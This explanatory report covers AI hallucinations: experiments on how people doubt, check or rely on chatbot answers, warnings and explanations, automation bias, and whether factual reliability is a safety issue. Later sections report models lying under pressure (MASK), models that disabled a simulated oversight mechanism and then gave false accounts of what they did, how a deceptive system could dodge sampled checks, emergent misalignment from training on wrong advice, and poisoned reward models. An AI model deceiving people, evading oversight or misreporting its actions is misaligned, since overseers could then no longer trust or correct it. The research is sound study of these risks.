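Someone who gets a false answer may doubt it, check it or act on it, and studies often treat these as one behaviour. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism, which means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, from verification and reliance.

People who doubt an AI's answer may not check it, and those who do check may still get it wrong. A patient may doubt the dose a chatbot suggests and take it anyway because the pharmacy is closed. Another may look the dose up, misread the leaflet and take the wrong amount. A third may ignore the chatbot without having found any mistake, which helps only if the advice was bad.

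All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine doubt. If a warning label leaves people's decisions unchanged, a study that records only decisions can't show whether they ignored the warning or took it seriously and then checked badly. A more prominent warning might help people who ignored the label, but it would not help those who checked badly.

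Chat records give some idea of what people do outside the laboratory. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on. The study didn't assess which answers were true, so 28.7% isn't the share of errors that people caught. It also counted users as accepting an answer if they checked it elsewhere without saying so in the chat.

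Some users also questioned answers much more often than others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of answers.

The chatbots gave users little to check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably too high, since about a third of the phrases that Biswas and Lin checked by hand were false matches. The 1.3% may be too low, because the exported records may have lost some links. The conversations date from 2025 or earlier. The gap is still large, and an answer that mentions "official guidance" without linking to it sounds verified even though users have no easier way to check it.

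### Four experiments with a persuasive adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust an AI system that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth or a billiard ball is smoother for its size. People in an earlier trial run got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

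Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer, to test how much its earlier accuracy mattered. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

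In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. The fifth and last question in both was one the participant felt unsure about, and the model argued for the right answer in about half the cases. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned this feedback at random. It also made persuasion harder by using a fifth question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model persuaded the participant on the last question.

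| Participant's view and adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure; adviser always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure; adviser right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure; adviser always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct; adviser always right until then | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct; adviser always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to the last conversation. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser.

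The 67% is the share of people who were almost certain of a correct answer but gave it up because a model that had been right four times told them something false. Feedback had taught them that the model was reliable, which made its one error more convincing.

Feedback partly protected people from the consistently wrong adviser. Among unsure participants, 61% still followed it after seeing it fail four times, although Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the exit survey, these participants rated the adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so their doubts were evidently not enough to change what they did.

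A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the participant's original answer. In first conversations where the participant and adviser disagreed, before any adviser had a track record, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with a human 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors.

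The human advisers were other participants arguing for an assigned answer, and probably few of them knew much about the subject. Even when their assigned answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would trust a chatbot over a doctor or an experienced colleague.

### When the truth had an advantage

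If false arguments were less convincing than true ones, people could catch some errors by discussing them. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the model's record could not explain the outcome. The model persuaded the participant 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

This difference depended on how confident participants were in their original answers. The estimated advantage of the truth was about one percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%, mainly because people who were both confident and correct were harder to talk out of their answers. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The advantage was smallest when participants were unsure, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know.

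The advantage also required a conversation. In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer, and these messages were no more persuasive when true than when false. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, a gap that may be due to chance. A fluent model can probably defend a false answer better than most people can.

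Participants who rated themselves more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about real experts. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat more resistant.

Three of the experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth used American adults recruited online. Nobody earned more for being right. The researchers told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so, so the experiments show how well people judge an answer from the conversation alone, but not how many would have checked it elsewhere. The models had also been told to mislead people, and Jones and colleagues suggest that advisers might be even more persuasive when their errors are accidental. Five short chats in one sitting may also poorly represent a year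 of using the same assistant.

### Why people seldom find out

The feedback in these experiments was immediate and certain, which is rare in ordinary use. The effects of bad financial or dietary advice can take months or years to appear, and by then the person may not remember where the advice came from. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the chatbot's suggestions about the cover letter. Some questions, such as who was at fault in a family quarrel, never get a definite answer.

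The error may also harm someone else, such as a job applicant, without the person who asked the chatbot ever finding out. The engineer at Meta got unusually clear feedback because the bad advice caused a security incident.

Programming gives faster feedback than most work, since code that calls a function that doesn't exist fails as soon as it runs. But code with a security hole may run for years without obvious problems. Feedback can also mislead. Someone who takes a useless cold remedy on a chatbot's advice may recover after a week and conclude that the chatbot was right.

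People's own suspicions don't seem to make up for this. When participants in the third experiment got no feedback, they accepted the model's claim in 81% of early disagreements where it was right and 48% where it was wrong. They evidently resisted some of the false claims, yet they trusted the consistently wrong adviser no less in the final conversation. Rejecting a claim doesn't seem to have made them see its source as unreliable.

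### Warnings

The simplest way to encourage caution is a general warning, such as the note under many chatbots that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three written cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other of two possible diagnoses. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

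This result is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title implies. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave the AI advice little weight to begin with, so a warning could not have reduced it much.

A differently worded warning did better in an experiment with 400 American online workers (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*). Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and estimated how many objects were in each of two pictures. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was good about half the time, and answered again.

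One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. For the last group, they removed the stated answer, so participants had to work it out from the argument. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions when their first answer was different.

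| Form of the advice | Switched to a correct answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good switches to bad ones. Highlighting and hiding the answer made people more cautious about wrong advice, but also seemed to make them follow less of the correct advice. On the estimation task, nothing clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The reminder's success on two logic questions is therefore weak evidence for putting one under every answer. Bo and colleagues also expect that people who see the same message every day may learn to ignore it.

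Making people generally more cautious can do more harm than good when the model is usually right. Suppose people disagree with a model 100 times and the model is right in 90 of those cases. If they react as they did in this experiment, highlighting would stop them from following about two wrong answers and about 13 correct ones, compared with ordinary advice. The fall in switches to correct answers was not statistically significant, so the true number of correct answers lost could be much smaller.

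### Explanations and sources

An explanation should help people spot a wrong answer by showing the reasoning behind it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

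| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of the drop for wrong answers. Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the row with both explanations and sources is the closest to ordinary use.

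The best design also depends on how accurate the model is. At Theta's actual accuracy of 50%, people did slightly better with sources alone than with both sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, about 74% of their answers would have been correct with both, compared with about 69% with sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, even though the links were real and tended to be accurate, compared with 24% for those who didn't click. Those who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with, so the benefit of clicking could be smaller than this difference suggests. Poor links would presumably help even less, and could make a wrong answer look better supported.

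Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported a "yes" answer about Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions helped, but people still usually accepted the wrong answer even though the explanation contained evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on other AI tools in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

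### Marked uncertainty and known weaknesses

A warning that appears only on doubtful answers should be more useful than one that appears on all of them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which information about a model's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice or reduced overreliance. One of them used plain phrases such as "I'm not sure but...". In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, however, people asked for evidence only slightly more often when the AI's wording was cautious. Such warnings also depend on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. If it confidently repeated a myth, the answer would carry no warning, and readers might take that as a sign that the answer was safe.

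People may also judge AI answers better if they know where a system tends to fail. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described in a review by Blanchard and colleagues, telling people about a system's typical failures helped them find errors and rely on AI advice more appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, users who know that an assistant often gives last year's voting deadlines could focus on checking those answers. In another study in the review, Spearing and colleagues lowered people's trust in AI as a source of information, but this did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

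Specific information about a model's weaknesses therefore looks more promising than general distrust, though few studies have tested it. Blanchard and colleagues note that no study in their review compared risky subjects with safer ones in the same experiment, so nobody has shown that people check more when they know a subject is error-prone. Descriptions of weaknesses also have to be updated as models change, and some chatbots change within weeks.

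Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce overreliance. Deciding first takes more effort, so people would probably accept it when getting a diagnosis but not when looking up a recipe.

### Automation bias

Long before chatbots, pilots and other operators of automated systems had similar trouble noticing errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system didn't flag. *Complacency* is the related habit of watching a system less closely because it usually works.

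*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes work by Skitka and colleagues in which people using a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the field found this problem in experts as well as beginners. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) summarizes the review as finding that training alone did not prevent it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a recent medical trial consistent with this. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who got ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still scored lower in diagnosis.

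As an AI system becomes more accurate, people can become less likely to notice its remaining mistakes, because checking turns up fewer mistakes and so they check less. They also lose practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that reliable automation leaves its operators with rarer and harder emergencies, and with less practised skills to handle them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this argument to AI systems that write and repair software.

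Checking less can be perfectly sensible for the person concerned. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches every error, while an uncaught error costs an hour to repair. Checking is worthwhile if

chance of an error × 60 minutes > 2 minutes

which means when more than one answer in 30 is wrong. With an error rate of 10%, a sensible user checks everything and no errors get through. If the rate falls to 1%, the same user stops checking, and one answer in 100 is now an uncaught error. The user is better off, because the average cost per answer has dropped from 2 minutes to 0.6. But if uncaught errors mostly hurt customers or patients, the user saves two minutes per answer and other people bear the cost.

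The older research supports the general claim that people miss errors in automation they trust. There is less evidence about how people respond as chatbots improve. The most relevant comes from the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which the model argued for a false answer in some final conversations. It persuaded people 96% of the time if it had always been right before, and 71% if it had been right half the time, though these groups had only 24 and 21 people. Taken at face value, people were about a third more likely to accept an error from the model with the better record. If errors had become half as common, this increase would offset only part of the benefit.

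There is also a limit to how much worse people's checking can get. If they already accept more than half of a model's errors, halving the errors must reduce the number that get through, assuming they use the model as much as before. More accurate models could therefore lead to more uncaught errors mainly where people now catch most of them, such as in careful code review. Without feedback, a better record made no difference in these experiments. People who never learn how accurate their chatbot is may not become less careful as it improves, because they trusted it from the start. None of these experiments compared an assistant that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 99%, which would be a more useful comparison for current models.

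### Rejecting correct advice

People also sometimes reject good advice. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants whose first answer to a logic question was wrong rejected ordinary, correct advice about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when Theta gave a right answer with no explanation or source. The doctors in the NOHARM study left many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans.

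In research by Dietvorst and colleagues, described in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who had made the same mistake. This tendency, called *algorithm aversion*, suggests that noticing a mistake could put people off an assistant that is still more accurate than they are. False alarms also often cause people to stop using an automated system.

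It is hard to predict whether someone will trust an AI system too much or too little. The medical students who saw ChatGPT's feedback kept their own diagnosis about 84% of the time, while most of the unsure psychology students gave up their answers after a few minutes of chat. Medical students have training in diagnosis and may feel responsible for it. They also read only one piece of feedback, while the psychology students faced an adviser that answered their objections. The experiment can't show whether the medical students were wrong to keep their first diagnosis, because Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made the cases ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses.

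## Is factual reliability a separate safety problem?

Factual reliability needs some safety work of its own, mainly because the usual controls on AI systems limit what a system does without checking what it states. But most false answers are too trivial to be a safety matter, and the serious ones share some causes and remedies with deliberate deception. Critics also have good reason to object to treating accuracy as a safety goal, since it tends to improve as models do.

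### Controls on actions

Engineers contain AI agents in several ways. Permissions determine which files and accounts an agent can reach, isolation keeps its mistakes inside a separate environment, and undo functions reverse its changes. None of these checks whether the agent's text is true. A permission system that stops an agent from deleting a database will still let it write "you can safely delete this database".

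The person who reads that sentence may have permission to delete the database. An agent with no access of its own can therefore contribute to any damage its readers are able to do, as happened at Meta. People still act on what models tell them, but security specialists have lately paid more attention to what agents do directly. When OWASP (2026), an open community that publishes security guidance, announced its new list of risks for applications built on language models, one sponsor said that agents change the question "from what a model can say to what a system can do", which is right about agents that act directly.

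The argument from permissions has a gap, because companies can also restrict the people who act on advice. If two engineers must approve a risky change, or if software tries the change on 1% of servers first, bad advice does less damage whether it came from a chatbot or a colleague. Containment can therefore limit the harm from false statements if an organisation applies it to the final action as well as to the AI system. A hospital can do this, since a pharmacist may query a strange prescription. Someone taking pills at home usually has no such protection, and can't undo a dose after swallowing it.

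### Honest and wrong

Much safety research is meant to stop AI systems from deceiving people or pursuing goals of their own. Even if it succeeded completely, AI systems would still make honest mistakes. Deception and honest mistakes are hard to separate in practice, because many tests that developers describe as measuring honesty only check whether answers are correct.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A "pressure prompt" describes a situation in which a false statement would be useful. The researchers also ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree,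 the researchers treat them as the model's "belief", which here means only a consistent answer and does not imply consciousness.

The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief itself is false. Evasive replies don't count as lies. For the poverty question, this gives four possible outcomes.

| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Honest? | True? |
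|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |

The statement in the second row would pass an honesty test, although it misleads a reader as much as the lie in the third. In the last row, the model contradicts its belief but happens to state the truth, so a fact-checker would find no error.

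Among ten well-known models, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that accuracy and honesty are distinct, but weaker evidence that scale makes models dishonest, because larger models may just be better at complying with the pressure prompt.

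The benchmark's lying rates are a poor guide to how often a chatbot lies to the person asking. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later work that uses the benchmark, describes its six kinds of pressure, which include requests to generate disinformation and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In such cases the user may know that the text is false, and the person at risk is whoever reads it later. The rates also come from models that are now old, and the automated grading matched human labels in only 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples.

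A small calculation shows why a developer has to work on both properties. Suppose a model holds the right belief on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and under pressure it contradicts its belief 30% of the time, whether the belief is right or wrong. Its statements are then false in 34% of cases:

0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.34

Perfect honesty would lower this to 10%, and perfect knowledge without any gain in honesty would lower it to 30%.

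### Does greater capability solve it?

If accuracy rises with computing power, developers may fix much of the problem by building better models. Ren and colleagues warn of *safetywashing*, or presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Their complaint is about honesty, but it is also a reason not to call all factual accuracy a safety goal, because a company could relabel its quiz scores as safety research without doing anything new.

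But factual reliability also includes declining to answer when unsure, and greater capability doesn't produce that by itself. For example, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience was far from the best at declining.

A more capable model has fewer gaps in its knowledge, so it gives fewer false answers, but developers still have to decide how it should behave when it doesn't know. Abstention, or declining to answer, is perhaps the part of factual reliability that most merits separate safety work, because it depends on deliberate choices about training and scoring.

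### Ordinary product quality

Factual reliability is part of a chatbot's quality, which its maker already has reason to improve, but some errors also affect safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks and the evidence for them, defines reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intended, which could equally be a definition of quality. Safety and quality overlap when a chatbot gives a wrong dose of medicine, as they do in a car's brakes. Most errors, such as a wrong release date for a film, affect only quality, which is a good reason to concentrate on the consequential ones.

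It also assumes that customers notice faults and switch to a competitor. In the experiments on trust, people who got no feedback followed an adviser that was always wrong about as readily as one that was always right, so a company may gain little from being right more often. The researcher Sandra Wachter argues in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024) that current incentives favour limiting liability and maximising profit over making models truthful. Her claim seems too strong for business customers, who can test a system before paying for it, but it is more convincing for people who ask a free chatbot about a rash.

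Human advisers are often wrong, but usually independently of one another. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance on generative AI from the American standards institute, warns of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decisions depend on the same model and so go wrong together. Suppose 1,000 doctors face the same question, for one patient each, and each doctor has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. About ten patients will get the wrong treatment. If all the doctors follow one model with a 1% chance of getting it wrong, usually no patient is affected, but one time in a hundred all 1,000 are. The average is ten patients either way. Health services could probably cope with ten errors more easily than with a thousand at once, though a company that discovers a repeated error can correct it for everybody.

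Better models and better search may well shrink the problem, which would reduce the need for special safety work on wrong answers over time. So far the results for search are mixed, as tests with real chatbot users' questions showed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that existing techniques reduce failures but don't reach the reliability that critical fields require. The prospect of improvement also does little to help a hospital decide whether to trust the system it uses today.

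The hardest objection to answer is that money spent on checking chatbot answers can't be spent on preventing people from losing control of advanced AI systems, which some experts think could happen, with outcomes as bad as human extinction. Suppose a disaster that would kill a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which gives 100 expected deaths a year. Wrong medical advice to 100 million users would cause as many deaths if it killed one user in a million each year. Nobody knows the real numbers, and anyone who puts a noticeable probability on extinction will get a much larger figure for the catastrophic risk.

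This is a reasonable argument for spending more on catastrophic risks than on wrong answers, but a weaker one for spending nothing on wrong answers. Much of the work on wrong answers suits doctors, librarians and fact-checkers, few of whom would otherwise study loss of control. Researchers who do study loss of control also need accurate statements from models, for instance when a model summarises the results of a safety test.

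### When agents read each other's claims

The line between advice and action is less clear for agents. An agent that sends an email both makes a statement and takes an action, and the reader may be another agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research-review systems in which a lead agent divides a question among several others, so errors can pass from one agent to the next. Suppose five agents work in sequence, each relying on the one before and each with a 2% chance of adding an error. If none corrects an earlier error, the final result contains an error 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵), and perhaps no person has read the step that introduced it.

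According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the definition in OWASP's 2026 list now covers false or misleading information credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action.

When an AI agent acts on a false claim from another agent, its permissions limit the damage it can do, and engineers can tighten those permissions. This weakens the argument that permissions are no help against false statements. That argument is stronger when a person acts on the claim, because the limit is then the person's own authority. Even with tighter permissions, engineers would still need to check claims to reduce how often the agent does something wrong that it is permitted to do.

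Attackers can also exploit false statements. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes attackers who look for names of software packages that coding assistants often invent, then publish malicious packages under those names. The assistant's mistake involves no bad intent, but its suggestion persuades developers to install the malicious package. Checking that a package exists would no longer be enough to catch the mistake, because the attacker has already published one under that name.

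### Catching lies and mistakes

An AI system that deliberately deceived people would also do so largely through statements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Anyone who compared such an account with the computer's logs could see that it was false without having to know whether it was a lie or a mistake. Checking claims therefore gives some protection against both deception and error.

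Checking a sample of claims is less effective against a system that is trying to avoid detection. If 1% of an agent's claims are false at random, an inspector who checks 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one error. A deceptive system that can predict which claims the inspector will check can lie only in the others, and the inspector will find none of the lies. It could also mislead people by leaving facts out, which MASK excludes by design.

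Intent matters again when operators decide how to respond to a false statement. Replacing an outdated document may be enough if it caused the error, but if the system was hiding something, they should probably stop using it and re-examine all its earlier answers.

### Training on bad advice

Training a model on wrong advice can also do damage. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers first found this with insecure computer code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues then tested it with false advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

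A team at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question, and trained copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. It then gave the models 44 prompts on other topics and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the models trained on wrong advice became misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. For health, a mild effect appeared when only 25% of the training answers were wrong.

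Wang and colleagues think the training strengthens a character that the model learned to imitate during pretraining. They found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that grew stronger in the misaligned models. Boosting it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. But boosting it increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors. Other patterns, such as one linked to sarcasm, did increase factual errors. Malice and inaccuracy therefore seem to be partly separate inside the model.

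The effect was easy to reverse. When a model trained on insecure code was retrained on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Retraining it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5% but didn't fully fix the original fault, as that version still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

Later experiments suggest that the danger depends heavily on how developers train the model. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models trained on bad or risky advice showed a significant effect, at 18%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early usually avoids the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance, though training on reckless medical advice caused harm early. The same paper has the most direct evidence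 on whether factual reliability is a separate problem. Of 15 cases in which training did harm, only five showed both emergent misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a developer who tests for one could easily miss the other.

Bad advice may matter more in *reward models*, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. The model never preferred harmful advice in their tests before this training, but afterwards it did so in 86.0% of pairs from seven other fields. When the training pairs were financial, the figure was 97.3%. A comparison model trained to prefer polite answers chose harmful ones only 9.5% of the time. The harmful training lowered the overall score on a standard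 benchmark by only about five points, so somebody who downloaded such a model might not notice the problem.

Every label in these reward-model experiments was deliberately wrong, whereas human raters who miss errors still judge many answers correctly. None of this research suggests that giving someone the wrong voting deadline makes a chatbot malicious. But a company that checks its training data for false advice may also prevent some wider misbehaviour.

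### How official schemes classify false statements

NIST lists "confabulation", its term for confidently stated false content, as one of 12 risks of generative AI. It links confabulation to several qualities of trustworthy systems, including "safe" and "valid and reliable", so it treats the problem as one of both safety and quality. It covers over-reliance under a separate risk, about how people and AI systems interact, and the spread of false information through society under another. In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group the risks, which classes confabulation as a technical fault and the interaction risk as human misuse, though "misuse" is a harsh term for believing an answer.

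OWASP's 2025 list puts overreliance in the same entry as false information, which makes sense because false information does harm when people rely on it. The entry states that this harm needs no attacker, as with an inaccurate medical chatbot. It ranked ninth of ten in 2025 and seventh in 2026, when OWASP began to weigh expert opinion against records of thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", or giving a system too much power to act, is a separate entry and ranks third. Infosecurity Magazine reports that false information is among the top risks by frequency of incidents.

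The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts hallucination under "reliability challenges", next to its section on loss of control. It says failures by agents could be more harmful than those of systems that only produce text, because people may have no chance to intervene. Automation bias appears much later, among risks to human autonomy, so a reader who consulted only the pages on reliability would miss the report's evidence on it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

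The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm that a system causes indirectly, so bad advice that someone follows can qualify. The OECD's public monitor correctly lists the Meta case as an incident, in an entry titled *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation, which the OECD doesn't present as its official view. The explanation attributes the breach to systems "autonomously acting without authorization" and leaves out the employee who followed the advice.

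The large AI companies also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards these would require. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, tracked capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It did not track everyday factual errors, although OpenAI reports on them in its system cards. Leaving them out is defensible in a document about the most severe harms, but it means that a high error rate would not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards.

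### Proposed duties to tell the truth

Some researchers want rules aimed at false statements themselves. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed judging AI systems by whether their statements are true, whatever the systems believe, so that nobody has to establish those beliefs. This standard also addresses what they call "strategic delusion", in which a system that developers reward for saying something false and penalise for dishonesty can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

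They would also judge the statement instead of the harm it causes, because tracing harm is expensive and some victims never learn that they were misled. Since no system can always be right, the standard would forbid only *negligent falsehoods*, meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A made-up birthday would probably violate the standard, while an error found in every reference book probably wouldn't. The standard could rise as systems improved. One kind of institution would rule on disputed statements, and another would certify systems before and after release.

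Evans and colleagues see a serious danger that a government or political group could take over the institutions they propose and use them for censorship or propaganda. They suggest targeting only egregious untruths, leaving systems free to offer unconventional theories, and not tying later decisions too closely to earlier ones. The standard is also weak because a system could meet it by refusing to answer or by giving true but incomplete advice. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests.

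Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are more worried about errors too small for such a rule. They define *careless speech* as confident output with subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias, produced without regard for the truth. They think it does more harm than obvious hallucinations because it gradually wears down the knowledge that science, education and democratic debate depend on. They found few duties to tell the truth in European law, mostly binding particular professions, sectors or state bodies. They propose a legal duty on providers to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes and to draw on a wider range of sources.

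Such a duty would be hard to enforce. Wachter and colleagues accept that the harm is difficult to measure. A court can compare a dose with a medical reference, but it would struggle to decide whether an answer had oversimplified the causes of a war. The negligent-falsehood standard would be easier to apply but would miss much of what worries them. A regulator could start with this narrower standard in fields such as medicine and voting, where official sources already give many of the answers.

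## How are a model's claims checked against outside evidence?

The standard way to check an answer is to split it into separate claims, search for evidence on each one, and correct or remove those that the evidence doesn't support. Software can do all of this, but the best automated checker in a 2026 comparison passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. Some fields have much stronger checks, such as programming, where people can run the code, and mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof.

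### Checking an answer claim by claim

FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) established the method of splitting a language model's long answer into small facts and checking each one against outside evidence. FActScore measures the share of facts that a reliable source supports. SAFE uses a language model to split the answer and web searches to find the evidence.

Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented ferry: "The Gull Island ferry runs all year. It leaves Eastport at 9 a.m. and takes 40 minutes. The boat dates from 1998 and carries 12 cars. It is the prettiest crossing on the coast."

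The checker first splits the paragraph into claims. It drops the last sentence because evidence can't show it to be true or false, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) requires of a claim. It then rewrites each claim to make sense alone, because a search for "it takes 40 minutes" would find nothing useful and a search for "the boat" might find a different boat. Next it searches for evidence, compares each claim with what it finds, and decides what to do.

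| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Evidence | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gull Island ferry runs all year | Timetable lists April to October only | Contradicted | Corrected |
| The Gull Island ferry leaves Eastport at 9 a.m. | Timetable agrees | Supported | Kept |
| The ferry from Eastport to Gull Island takes 40 minutes | Timetable agrees | Supported | Kept |
| The Gull Island ferry's boat dates from 1998 | Nothing relevant | Undecided | Removed |
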